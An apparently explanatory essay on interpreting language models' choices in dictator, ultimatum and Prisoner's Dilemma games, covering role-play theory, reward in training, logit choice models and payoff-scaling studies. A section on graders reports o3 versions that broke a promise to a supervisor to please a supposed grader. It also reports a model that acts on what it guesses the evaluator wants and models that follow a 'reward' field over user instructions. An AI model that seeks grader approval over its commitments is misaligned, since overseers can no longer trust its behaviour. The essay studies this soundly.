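Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model is playing a part even when nobody has assigned it one. After pretraining, a language model continues a text plausibly. To turn it into a chatbot, developers precede the user's message with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then that assistant's reply. The character changes as the conversation adds to the description or overrides it.

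They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model asked to think of an object gives consistent answers, but if the user regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This can happen because the model never chose a particular object, and its earlier answers only narrowed the set of objects that would fit.

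The same thing can happen with the $10. A prompt that asks for "a person who wants the money" fits many people, and each new sample may continue the text as a different one of them. A mix of $5, $7 and $10 across 100 samples could then fairly represent a varied population instead of being noise around one player's favorite division. But all the samples come from one model, so taking more of them would not correct a bias in how it represents that population.

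The account is more damaging for questions about the model's own preference. Shanahan and colleagues hold that it is "role-play all the way down" and that the underlying model has no authentic voice. They argue that it has no beliefs, preferences or goals, though a character it plays can appear to have them. On this view, asking a model to choose the division it prefers just prompts it to play a different character, perhaps an AI assistant talking about its preferences.

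It is uncertain how far this applies to the models researchers now test. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about the raw model before reinforcement learning, though they mention that companies also fine-tune their products to have friendly, polite personas. If training makes one character appear under almost any prompt, and that character divides money the same way each time, its preferences are stable enough to study. Game theory requires only stable preferences, and a character can rank outcomes whether or not the underlying model has preferences of its own.

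Sources also disagree about whether imitation can produce a real agent. A contributor to *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a large enough network trained on enough text by agents will tend to become an agent by learning to imitate them. Shanahan and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that once a model can send emails or otherwise affect the world, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so begins to look "a little moot". In a game with hypothetical payoffs, the model has no such effects, so the difference matters more there than in most of its work.

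Researchers can check whether a model's choices are stable. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes a method for dictator games that varies the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and rewords the task in neutral ways. If the model's division changes when only the neutral wording changes, it is a poor guide to any preference, including the character's.

### Points with no stated use

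The five meanings cause trouble mainly when a single study combines several of them. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) combines three. Kader and Lee tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in games that economists use to measure how many steps ahead people reason. In the best known of these, the beauty contest, 11 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and chooses about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way chooses about 22. After k such steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches the Nash equilibrium of 0 as k grows. Kader and Lee estimate k from the models' choices.

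Kader and Lee's system prompt tells the model to "act as a human decision maker" and to produce the "responses that you like most", but they score its answers as if it were trying to win. A model that answers 77 because it likes 77 has followed the second instruction, yet its answer will be classified as random. People in this game mostly reason zero to two steps ahead, so a model that imitates a person well would choose a number such as 33 or 22. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned further than people usually do, and Kader and Lee count this in their favor even though the prompt told them to act as a human.

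Kader and Lee left money out "to avoid issues with incentives". In the beauty contest, the prompt attaches no prize to winning, and in the other two games the models collect points that have no stated use. Leaving money out avoids promising payments that nobody will make, but it doesn't give the models a reason to want the points. The prompts closely follow instructions written for human experiments, and one still mentions a test that participants must pass to take part. The human participants had a stake in the outcome, but the prompts don't give the models one.

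Unless the points have a stated use, it isn't clear what counts as doing well. Points could be something to accumulate or a way of ranking the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from earlier, a player who wants points prefers mutual cooperation (3 each) to mutual defection (1 each), but a player who wants to finish ahead is indifferent, since both are ties. This ambiguity is rare with money, because people have uses for it that don't depend on what the other player got.

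Before the games, Kader and Lee checked whether the models understood the rules by giving them the other players' numbers and asking which number "earns you the most". This plainly asks for a calculation, and all six models answered appropriately in the standard beauty contest. A model that then reasons four steps ahead in a game has shown that it can, even if the request is odd. But the check doesn't explain why a model might stop after one step. It may be unable to go further, may be imitating a person, or may have picked a number it favors.

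Brookins and DeBacker's test of GPT-3.5 has a similar mismatch. Their dictator game prompt, reproduced in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, asks the model to "pretend that you are a human in this single-shot game". People asked to divide money often don't maximize their own share, so part of the poor play that Brookins and DeBacker reported may be the model imitating people as instructed.

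### Payoffs without a goal

Some prompts describe the payoffs and ask for a move without stating a goal. Morge's *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing models in economic games, treats the model's choice in such cases as its preference. In the project's dictator game, the model is asked to divide $100 but isn't told what to aim for. GPT-4.5 and four other models each kept a median of $50, and two others each kept a median of $60.

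*PyGAAMAS* says these choices reflect "intrinsic preferences", but it also suggests that the $50 answers come from biases in the training text, such as how often a term occurs. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since a model that writes "50" because that number often follows the word "split" is completing a phrase rather than expressing a preference. In a second version of the test, when asked to write a short program that divides the money, GPT-4.5 produced one that keeps about 70 percent. If uninstructed choices reveal intrinsic preferences, GPT-4.5 has a different preference when it writes code than when it answers directly.

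When a prompt doesn't include a goal, the model has to infer what kind of question it is facing. It might treat the task as an exercise in game theory and keep everything, or as a question of manners and split equally. Either answer is reasonable, because nobody said what the division was for. The answer still shows how the model tends to interpret incomplete instructions, which is useful to know because users will often give them.

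The project applies its own rule inconsistently. In its ultimatum game, two of the models typically refused an offer of $40 out of $100, and the project's description calls their behavior "irrational". But under the rule for dictators, an uninstructed refusal should also count as a preference, like the refusal of Weibull's responder.

One of the project's tests does suit the question about preference. The model makes 25 investment decisions, dividing 100 points between two assets whose prices change, and a formula measures how close its choices come to maximizing some stable preference. GPT-4.5 scored 1, the maximum. The test's strength is that it does not depend on the model wanting more money. But consistent choices, though necessary for a stable preference, are not enough to show one. A program with a fixed habit of putting 50 points in each asset would also score 1, because identical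 choices cannot contradict one another.

### Told to be selfish, trained to be fair

Many studies assign the model a preference instead of looking for one. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024), which discusses both kinds of study, describes one in which a researcher prompted a GPT model to care about fairness. The model then made higher offers in the ultimatum game and refused unfair ones more often. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave models selfish, inequality-averse or efficiency-minded personas in dictator games, and they mostly chose accordingly. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) used sentences such as "You have a stronger preference for another player's interest" and scored how accurately the models acted on them. When the prompt assigns a preference, departing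 from it is again a mistake, but a mistake in following instructions or staying in character. It doesn't show what the model would prefer without the assignment.

The difficult case is a model trained to be fair and then told to be selfish. If it shares the $10, it has made a mistake under the plain instruction. But the same answer can be read as evidence of the model's own dispositions, and it is then more informative than an uninstructed split because the disposition held up against an instruction. A researcher can't tell from that answer alone whether it reflects a mistake or a disposition.

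PyGAAMAS helps somewhat here because it gives each model several different instructions. The dictator chooses among four divisions of $1,000, all of which waste part of the money.

| Instruction | Dictator keeps | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own income | $500 | $100 |
| Maximize the recipient's income | $100 | $500 |
| Maximize the total | $400 | $300 |
| Maximize the smaller of the two incomes | $325 | $325 |

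When the models were told to maximize their own income, GPT-4.5 always took the $500, the version of Qwen3 in the test never did, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 6 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have had trouble with instructions in general, since it also followed the instruction to protect the poorer player only 3 percent of the time and the instruction to favor the recipient only 20 percent of the time. When told to maximize the total, it once explained its choice by writing that "fairness is key here". Qwen3's results look more like a refusal to be selfish, since it followed the altruistic instruction 80 percent of the time and the selfish one never. But it chose the equal division only 36 percent of the time when instructed to, so a general commitment to equality can't explain its choices.

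What a fair-minded model should do also depends on whether it thinks the payoffs are hypothetical. If the $10 and the stranger are fictional, keeping all the money harms nobody, so fairness gives the model no reason to disobey an instruction to maximize its payoff. If the model thinks a real person may lose $5, fairness does give it a reason to disobey. An equal split could therefore come from a failure to follow the instruction or from caution about a recipient who might be real.

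### Why training reward is not a payoff

When developers train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, they have it produce answers, give each answer a score called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The way training uses the reward suggests that it is not the model's true payoff, in the sense of something the model has been trying to maximize.

Take a toy model that can give only two answers to the $10 prompt, keep everything or split equally. A single adjustable number s sets the probability of an equal split at

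p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

At the start s is 0, so the model splits equally half the time. The developers reward an equal split with 1 and keeping everything with 0. With a step size of 1, REINFORCE, one of the simplest training rules, adds the reward times (1 − p) to s after each equal split. The first rewarded split raises s to 0.5 and p to about 62 percent. The second raises s to about 0.88 and p to about 71 percent. An answer that keeps everything leaves s unchanged because its reward is 0.

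The reward is only a factor in a multiplication that the training program carries out. The model doesn't receive the reward and doesn't have to represent it. When training stops, s stops changing, and the model keeps splitting equally without being rewarded. A researcher who then scores the model by dollars kept will record poor play, even though the model is doing what its training rewarded. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and their developers use more elaborate rules, but the reward has the same function.

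Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that reward is neither a utility function nor, in general, the trained system's goal. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a model. In his example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates, but that gives it no reason to press the button itself, because its training has strengthened trash collection, not button pressing. Turner reserves "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

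Induced value works in Smith's laboratory because people want money before they arrive. In a forum comment on a study that compared models with people motivated by money, Turner objects that a model, by contrast, doesn't start out wanting reward and that reward simply updates it.

His critics reply that a system can learn to pursue reward even if the training rule has no such aim. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* describes two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. A second network, trained by the same rule, has a memory. It receives the history of its rewards as input and has trained through many such swaps. This network tracks the reward without further training, pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times after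 the swap before it changes over.

This matters for repeated games, where the experimenter writes the points from each round into the next prompt. A model whose training involved adapting to written scores might use those points as the second network uses its reward history, although the model itself doesn't change between rounds. The points would then guide its play, at least within the conversation, even though the developers gave their reward only during training.

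Another contributor to the same discussion claims more broadly that more capable agents will pursue reward more strictly because they predict it better, and that people already pursue reward, but badly. Turner's original argument covered a particular family of training methods, and he has since withdrawn part of it. He had reasoned that a system early in training couldn't pursue reward because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. In a later essay, he accepts that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. A model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and act it out. Turner adds that one could make a model prioritize reward simply by telling it to.

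### What a model believes about its grader

Newer evidence shows that beliefs about reward can affect a model's choices. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They further trained two copies of the same version on invented documents about the grader, the automatic process that scores answers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while the other's described one that rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

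A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when they had said that it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. Both versions were unfinished, and the size of the effect may differ in the released product.

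The result is some evidence against the view that reward only instills habits, but it doesn't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both finished the task and pleased the supposed grader, but his definition requires a choice between the two. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

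Their reasons for using documents instead of a sentence in the prompt also apply to economic games. A model may not believe an implausible statement in a prompt, or it may recognize the statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants. GPT-5.5 does this in one of their examples, where it chooses the users' preferred style of code over the grader's because it thinks the contrast is a test. If a game prompt promises a reward of 5 for defecting, a model may likewise disbelieve the promise or treat it as a test, and it can read the line without changing its beliefs about how anyone will grade the answer.

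Sometimes, though, a model treats a number in the prompt as a clue about grading. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt contains a user instruction and a separate field labelled "reward" that favors a different answer. Versions of o3 from late in reinforcement learning followed the field more often than earlier ones. They also followed it when it was labelled "score" or "grade", but not when the label was negative, such as "cost" or "loss".

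A model that keeps all $10 in a game may be aiming for a grader's approval rather than the money, and so may a model that splits the $10 equally. They would choose differently because one treats the game as a test of arithmetic and the other as a test of fairness.

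## Telling a missing stake from noise and from concern for others

A model might cooperate because of noise, concern for the other player or the lack of a stake. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a rule for how often a player with given preferences picks each action. Most use the logit choice rule, under which a player is more likely to pick actions it prefers but never certain to pick any one of them.

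### The logit choice rule

Under this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the action's expected utility and λ is the player's precision. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(U_C − U_D))),

where U_C and U_D are the expected utilities of cooperating and defecting. At λ = 0, P is one half. As λ rises, the player picks the better action more reliably. For any given λ above zero, expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The same formula turns a model's token scores into probabilities, with 1 divided by the temperature in place of λ.

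McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought this kind of noisy choice into game theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily according to expected utility and assumes that the others do too, so that everyone's beliefs match how the others play. As the noise shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the prompt says how the partner will play, the language model only has to respond to that belief and doesn't need to work out an equilibrium. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) treats equilibrium play and response to a stated belief as separate models of behavior.

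### Four players who all cooperate 40 percent of the time

A simple utility function can cover all the explanations:

U = s × own stated payoff + w × other player's stated payoff + n (only when cooperating).

Here s and w are the weights on the two players' points. The term n stands for a trained habit, such as treating cooperation as the nice answer however many points it earns. Economists use a similar term for the "warm glow" that people may get from the act of giving.

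Take the usual matrix, and let the prompt say that the partner cooperates half the time. If the model cooperates, it earns 1.5 points on average and the partner earns 4. If it defects, it earns 3 and the partner earns 0.5. Cooperating therefore costs the model 1.5 points and gives the partner 3.5. The logarithm of the odds of cooperating (the log-odds) is then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −1.5(λs) + 3.5(λw) + λn.

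In any game, with any number of actions, the choices depend on λ only through the products λs, λw and λn, because each exponent λU is a sum of these products, each multiplied by a quantity the experimenter already knows. Dividing λ by 100 and multiplying s, w and n by 100 therefore leaves the choices unchanged. Suppose one player cares fully about its points but chooses noisily (λ = 0.27, s = 1), and another barely cares but chooses precisely (λ = 27, s = 0.01). If their λw and λn also match, they behave identically in every game, and the experimenter can't tell them apart with any number of samples.

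If the model cooperates 40 percent of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405. That gives one equation for three unknown products, so many combinations fit. Four of them are especially useful to compare:

| Player | Products | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response to own payoff | λs = 0.27, λw = λn = 0 | 0.405 / 1.5 = 0.27 |
| Concern for the other | λs = 1, λw = 0.31, λn = 0 | (1.5 − 0.405) / 3.5 = 0.31 |
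| Habit of cooperating | λs = 1, λw = 0, λn = 1.09 | 1.5 − 0.405 = 1.09 |
| No stake | λs = λw = 0, λn = −0.41 | a slight habit of defecting |

The player with no stake might lean toward defecting because textbooks recommend it. Without any habit, it would cooperate half the time.

A single game gives even less information if the errors can take other forms. The logit rule assumes errors of the same typical size for both actions, which is why a selfish player cannot cooperate more than half the time. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) dropped that assumption in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* and proved that a quantal response equilibrium can then fit any pattern of play in a single game, provided every action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors are independent and average zero.

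Haile and colleagues' proof is easy to apply to the running example, where defecting is better by 1.5 points. Suppose a selfish player overrates cooperating by 2 points 65 percent of the time and underrates it by 3.71 points the rest of the time. The errors average zero, but the player cooperates 65 percent of the time, close to the model's rate of 65.4 percent in one-shot games. An error this lopsided is in effect a habit of cooperating. Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in one game shows little, and that a real test needs several games and an assumption about how errors change between them.

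### Choosing a scale

Choices reveal only the products, so researchers have to set the scale of utility themselves. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) set the weight on the model's own share of the money to 1 and used dictator games to estimate each model's aversion to inequality. They found that most of their models were more averse to it than people usually are. But each estimate is relative to the weight the model puts on money. A model that puts little weight on both money and inequality can get the same figure as one that puts a lot of weight on both, and the difference between them ends up in the estimate of noise.

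Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, instead make the sizes of the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to 1, because the overall scale would otherwise be confounded with precision. This is a sensible way to compare priorities, but it can't represent a player who cares about none of the three. One of the 24 profiles they wrote into prompts puts zero weight on every outcome, and they exclude it from comparisons between intended and estimated weights because its weights can't add up to 1. If researchers fit the formula to such a player's choices anyway, the missing stake will look like noise.

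With paid participants, researchers can reasonably set s to 1 and attribute a weak response to noise. A model's weak response may just as well come from a weak stake. Researchers can't separate these two explanations using payoff data alone, but they can tell a weak response from no response.

### Changing the payoffs

The experimenter can tell the four players apart by changing the prompt. The table shows how often each would choose the generous action, which pays 3 or 0.

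| Change to the prompt | Weak response | Concern | Habit | No stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Double all payoffs | 31% | 31% | 13% | 40% |
| Double only the model's payoffs | 31% | 13% | 13% | 40% |
| Double only the partner's payoffs | 40% | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| Exchange the names of the actions | 40% | 40% | 7% | 60% |

Doubling all payoffs doubles the terms in s and w but leaves n unchanged. The log-odds for weak response and for concern both go from −0.405 to −0.811, which gives 1 / (1 + e^0.811), or 31 percent. For habit, the log-odds become −3 + 1.09, or −1.91, which gives 13 percent. The habit figure is lower because the loss doubles from 1.5 points to 3 while the habit term stays at 1.09.

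When only the partner's payoffs double, the concerned player's log-odds of cooperating become −1.5 + 2 × 1.09, or 0.69, and its cooperation rises to 67 percent. The other players give no weight to the partner's points, so their cooperation rates don't change. One-sided scaling is therefore more informative than scaling all the payoffs, which can't distinguish concern from a weak response.

The original prompt and the two one-sided changes are enough to recover all three products. Suppose a model cooperates 40 percent of the time at first, 13 percent when its own payoffs double and 67 percent when the partner's do. Doubling its own payoffs lowers the log-odds by 1.5, so λs is 1. Doubling the partner's raises them by 1.09, so λw is 1.09 / 3.5, or 0.31. These two effects add up to the original log-odds (−1.5 + 1.09 = −0.41), so habit contributes nothing. The ratio of the weights is 0.31, which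 means a point for the partner affects this model's choice about a third as much as a point for itself.

Doubling the payoffs may have too small an effect to detect. With 100 samples per prompt, a drop from 40 to 31 percent could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is almost 7 points. Multiplying all payoffs by 5 would be a much stronger test. The predicted rate would then be about 12 percent for either weak response or concern, less than 1 percent for habit, and still 40 percent for no stake.

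The economists Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) ran the one-sided version with 32 students in *Private costs and public benefits*. Each student made ten decisions, each time choosing how many of 25 tokens to keep and how many to contribute to a group of two or four. A student earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they contributed earned them 2 or 4 cents and earned each other member between 2 and 12 cents. The students made all ten decisions without learning what the others had done, and were paid for one decision chosen at random.

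Students responded to both their own cost and the other person's gain. In groups of two where the other person received 6 cents per token, students contributed 7.7 tokens on average when each token cost them 3 cents, and 11.7 when it cost them 1 cent. With the cost held at 1 cent, average contributions rose from 6.7 tokens when the other person received 2 cents per token to 14.5 when they received 12, although contributions did not rise at every step in between.

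Goeree and colleagues fitted logit models, which allow for noise, to these choices. In the simplest model, the students would give up about 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Replacing concern for others with warm glow, a taste for giving itself, made the fit worse, and including both barely improved it. The same design would suit a language model, although the estimate of noise would be harder to interpret without payment.

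### Changing names, beneficiaries and the number of samples

The last row of the prediction table assumes that the habit is tied to the word "cooperate". If the experimenter swaps the two names, that word labels the option with the selfish payoffs, so a player with the habit has both the label and the payoffs as reasons to choose it. Players who respond only to payoffs ignore the swap. Neutral labels such as Affonso's J and F rule out a habit tied to a word, but a model that recognizes the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs may still have a habit tied to the game.

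Changing who receives the points while keeping the payoffs the same tests whether the recipient matters. If the prompt says that nobody will receive the partner's points, the player who showed concern for the partner has no reason to count them and should drop from 40 to 18 percent. The other three players should stay at 40. If nobody will receive the model's own points either, a player who wants payoffs to reach someone should ignore both sets of points.

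This helps answer a question that scaling leaves open. A high λs shows that the stated payoff affects the model's choices, but not why. A model that is only following an instruction to maximize its points will also respond strongly to them. If it responds just as strongly when the prompt says that nobody will get the points, it is probably treating them as a number to maximize.

Wording makes such comparisons difficult. Cook and colleagues asked models either to advise the person dividing the money or to play that person. Meta's Llama 4 Scout recommended giving away about 1 percent of the pot as an adviser, but gave away about 45 percent as the player. The model may be more careful with a client's money than with its own, or it may have treated the request for advice as an economics exercise.

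Another model, Mistral Small 3.1, recommended giving away about 1 percent as an adviser and gave away about 16 percent when the prompt addressed it directly as the player. It gave away about 44 percent when the prompt described the game in the third person and then assigned it the player's role. The two player versions have the same payoffs and give the model the same role, so wording alone changed the result by about 28 percentage points. That is more than the difference of about 15 points between the adviser version and the direct player version. OLMo 2 offered about half in all three versions.

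Repeating a prompt shows only whether a model's answer varies from one run to the next. If a model cooperates in 40 percent of 500 different games, it might cooperate 40 percent of the time in each, or always in 200 and never in the other 300. The second pattern suggests that something about the games determines the answer, perhaps a preference the researcher has left out of the formula. With one answer per game, the two patterns can look alike. Abels and colleagues therefore collected ten answers for 100 of their 500 scenarios and one answer for each of the rest.

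Repetition still measures the noise of the whole setup, including the sampling temperature. If the model answers with a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds and moves all four players from 40 to 31 percent. This changes the apparent precision but doesn't help separate the explanations. For the same reason, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that fitted values of λ mix the model's preferences with the temperature setting. It also points out that λ depends on the units. A precision of 0.27 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.0027 with payoffs in cents, so λ can be meaningfully compared between studies only if they measure payoffs in the same units.

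### When the predictions fail

The predictions above assume that the model expects its partner to cooperate with probability one half. If that probability is instead p, cooperating lowers the model's own payoff by 1 + p points and raises its partner's by 4 − p. The player with concern for the other would then cooperate 53 percent of the time when p is 0.1 and 28 percent of the time when p is 0.9. A change in the prompt that makes the partner seem friendlier could therefore change how often the model cooperates without changing its preferences. Larger payoffs might have this effect too, if the model expects people to be greedier when more is at stake.

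Abels and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the model the partner's rule, such as always contributing the same amount or copying the model's last move, and using the same rule in their calculations. The model may still not believe the stated rule. It may also expect the partner to reason as it does and choose the same action, as in the Kimi K2.6 trace described earlier. Cooperating then no longer lowers the payoff it expects.

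The prediction table assumes that λ stays the same when the payoffs double. If errors instead grow in proportion to the payoffs, λ halves, the products don't change, and players with a weak response or with concern for others stay at 40 percent, just like the player with no stake. This is a realistic possibility. Haile and colleagues cite several studies of people in which a single distribution of errors failed to fit different games, and in some of them the errors seemed to depend on the size of the payoffs.

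Lapses can also look like a missing stake. Abels and colleagues include a chance that the model ignores the game and picks an action at random. A player who does this 80 percent of the time, and otherwise always defects, cooperates 40 percent of the time however large the payoffs are. Yet it does care about its points when it isn't picking at random. Swapping the names of the actions would still distinguish the two players in this example, because this one would still cooperate 40 percent of the time, while the player with no stake would switch to 60 percent.

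Utility may not be linear in the payoff. If it rises with the square root, doubling all payoffs multiplies the differences in utility by only 1.41, and the player with a weak response goes from 40 to 36 percent instead of 31. If it rises with the logarithm, doubling adds the same amount to the utility of every outcome, so the player doesn't respond. (The zeros in the matrix would have to become small positive amounts, because zero has no logarithm.) Concern for others can also be nonlinear. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, students contributed 7.7 tokens when each token gave 6 cents to one person but only 4.9 when it gave 2 cents to each of three people, although a linear formula predicts the same contribution in both cases.

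Finally, a model may respond to the numerals instead of the amounts. It may have been trained on more examples of cooperation with some numbers than with others, or be worse at comparing decimals. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the textbook prediction that multiplying all payoffs by a constant should change nothing, and found that this scaling often changed how their models played. They note that the prediction applies only if the stated penalties are the model's whole utility and their numerical form doesn't matter. Their prompts also contain a persona and a story about a criminal interrogation, neither of which grows with the payoffs, so both could act like the habit term n.

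The prediction also assumes that the player makes no errors. A noisy player can respond to larger payoffs without violating game theory. Under the logit rule, however, the log-odds of cooperating in a one-shot game with fixed beliefs are linear in the payoff scale k, so cooperation can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay constant as k grows. If it rises and then falls, none of the four players fits. An experimenter who suspects that the numerals cause this pattern can write the same payoffs as $3 in one prompt and 300 cents in another. A player who cares about the money should treat the two prompts alike.

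## How models play when the stated payoffs change

Several research groups have changed the stated payoffs in standard games and recorded how language models react. Most raised both players' payoffs together, which doesn't distinguish a model's concern for the other player from a weak response to its own payoffs. But many models reacted in ways that neither explanation predicts, and small changes in wording often affected play more than large changes in payoffs.

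### Multiplying every payoff

Han and colleagues had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each against another copy of itself, at ten payoff scales from k = 0.01 to k = 1,000. The payoffs are penalties, so lower is better. At k = 1, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Every player had either a cooperative or a selfish persona, and the prompts came in five languages. Each model played 200 games at each scale, for a total of 200,000 moves across all models.

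A player who only wants the lowest expected penalty should ignore k, because multiplying every penalty by k doesn't change which choice has the lower expected penalty. This also holds for the total over ten rounds. The same is true of a player who gives the partner's penalties a fixed weight, because k multiplies those penalties too.

All five models reacted anyway. The persona effect in the table is the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish persona, in percentage points.

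| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Persona effect, k ≤ 0.1 | Persona effect, k ≥ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |

Grok's cooperation rate changed by 63.6 percentage points. It mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary size or larger. GPT's rate rose and then levelled off, Qwen's fell slightly, and Claude's dipped at some fractional scales before recovering. Because the models' rates often moved in opposite directions, the average over all five changed by only 15 points, and no model behaved like that average.

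Han and colleagues doubt that the models are simply copying how people react to stakes. In experiments on people, raising real stakes usually has a modest effect, which appears mainly when the sums are large relative to income. The effect tends to go in the same direction across studies of the same game. The models' reactions were much larger, differed in direction, and occurred largely at or below k = 1, where no person would notice a difference in stakes. Han and colleagues allow that the models may have learned a distorted version of the human response.

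Noise around a selfish preference doesn't explain the results either. A noisy player who minimizes its own penalties should defect more as the penalties grow, but Grok and GPT cooperated more. Under the logit rule, an effect on the log-odds that is just visible at k = 1 would also be a thousand times larger at k = 1,000, and the model would almost always make the same choice. But there was no clear pattern above k = 1, and the changes clustered among the small numbers. This suggests that the models were reacting more to how the penalties were written than to their size.

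The cooperation rates are also harder to interpret because all five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on the partner's. Grok was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate after it had cooperated, but only 19 points more likely after the partner had. A reaction to k in the first round could carry through the rest of the game, so ten cooperative moves may reflect little more than one decision.

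Han and colleagues also compare the models with an evolutionary simulation, in which players copy strategies that earn more. Larger payoffs make this copying more selective, so the share of players who always defect rises from 27 percent at the smallest scale to 100 percent at the largest. Among the language models, the share whose play resembles constant defection falls from 44 to 28 percent. Han and colleagues treat this contrast as only descriptive, since the models don't copy one another between games.

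### Penalties that look like rewards

The negative persona effects are the most puzzling numbers in the table. At the smallest scales, every model cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At those scales, Qwen cooperated at least 91 percent of the time with the selfish persona and at most 9 percent with the cooperative one, so its average cooperation rate of about one half does not reflect random choice.

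One explanation is that the models read the penalties as rewards. Cooperating then becomes the selfish choice, because it earns 10 instead of 6 if the partner defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner cooperates. Defecting becomes the generous choice, and mutual defection gives each player 6, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. A model that made this mistake but otherwise followed its persona perfectly would produce the reversed pattern.

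The Arabic and Chinese prompts could cause this misreading because they list penalties but tell the model to maximize a reward, but they can't be the only cause. If the persona effect reversed completely in those two languages and was zero in the other three, the average would be −40 points, far from Qwen's −91. The misreading would have to be common in the other languages too, and more common when the penalties are fractions. Researchers could check this by stating the same game's payoffs as rewards. If the misreading is real, some of the moves the study records as cooperation were attempts to maximize the stated payoff.

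Han and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Besides a distorted human response, they suggest that the fixed text of the prompt may matter more when the numbers are small, that models may represent fractions differently from whole numbers, or that companies' post-training may differ. They ran a small test of the idea about fractions with Gemini. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while going from k = 0.1 to k = 1 changed it by about 10. An extra zero is therefore not the cause, but other features of small numbers could be.

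### Larger sums in bargaining

When Andersen and colleagues tested villagers in northeast India on the ultimatum game, the villagers offered 24 percent of 20 rupees but only 12 percent of 20,000. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave nearly the same instructions to ten models, added a sum of 200,000 rupees, and also adapted the instructions for a dictator game. Each model answered 150 times for each combination of game, sum and starting wealth (either nothing or 493 rupees).

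Four models offered more than the villagers at every sum, two offered less at every sum, and the other four offered more at some sums and less at others. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily as the sum rose. The table shows some of the average offers as a share of the sum.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | not tested |
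| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 48% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| An offer of one rupee | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

(According to the identifiers in the appendix, the model labelled Opus 4.1 was Claude Opus 4.5, and the one labelled GPT-5.1 was GPT-5.)

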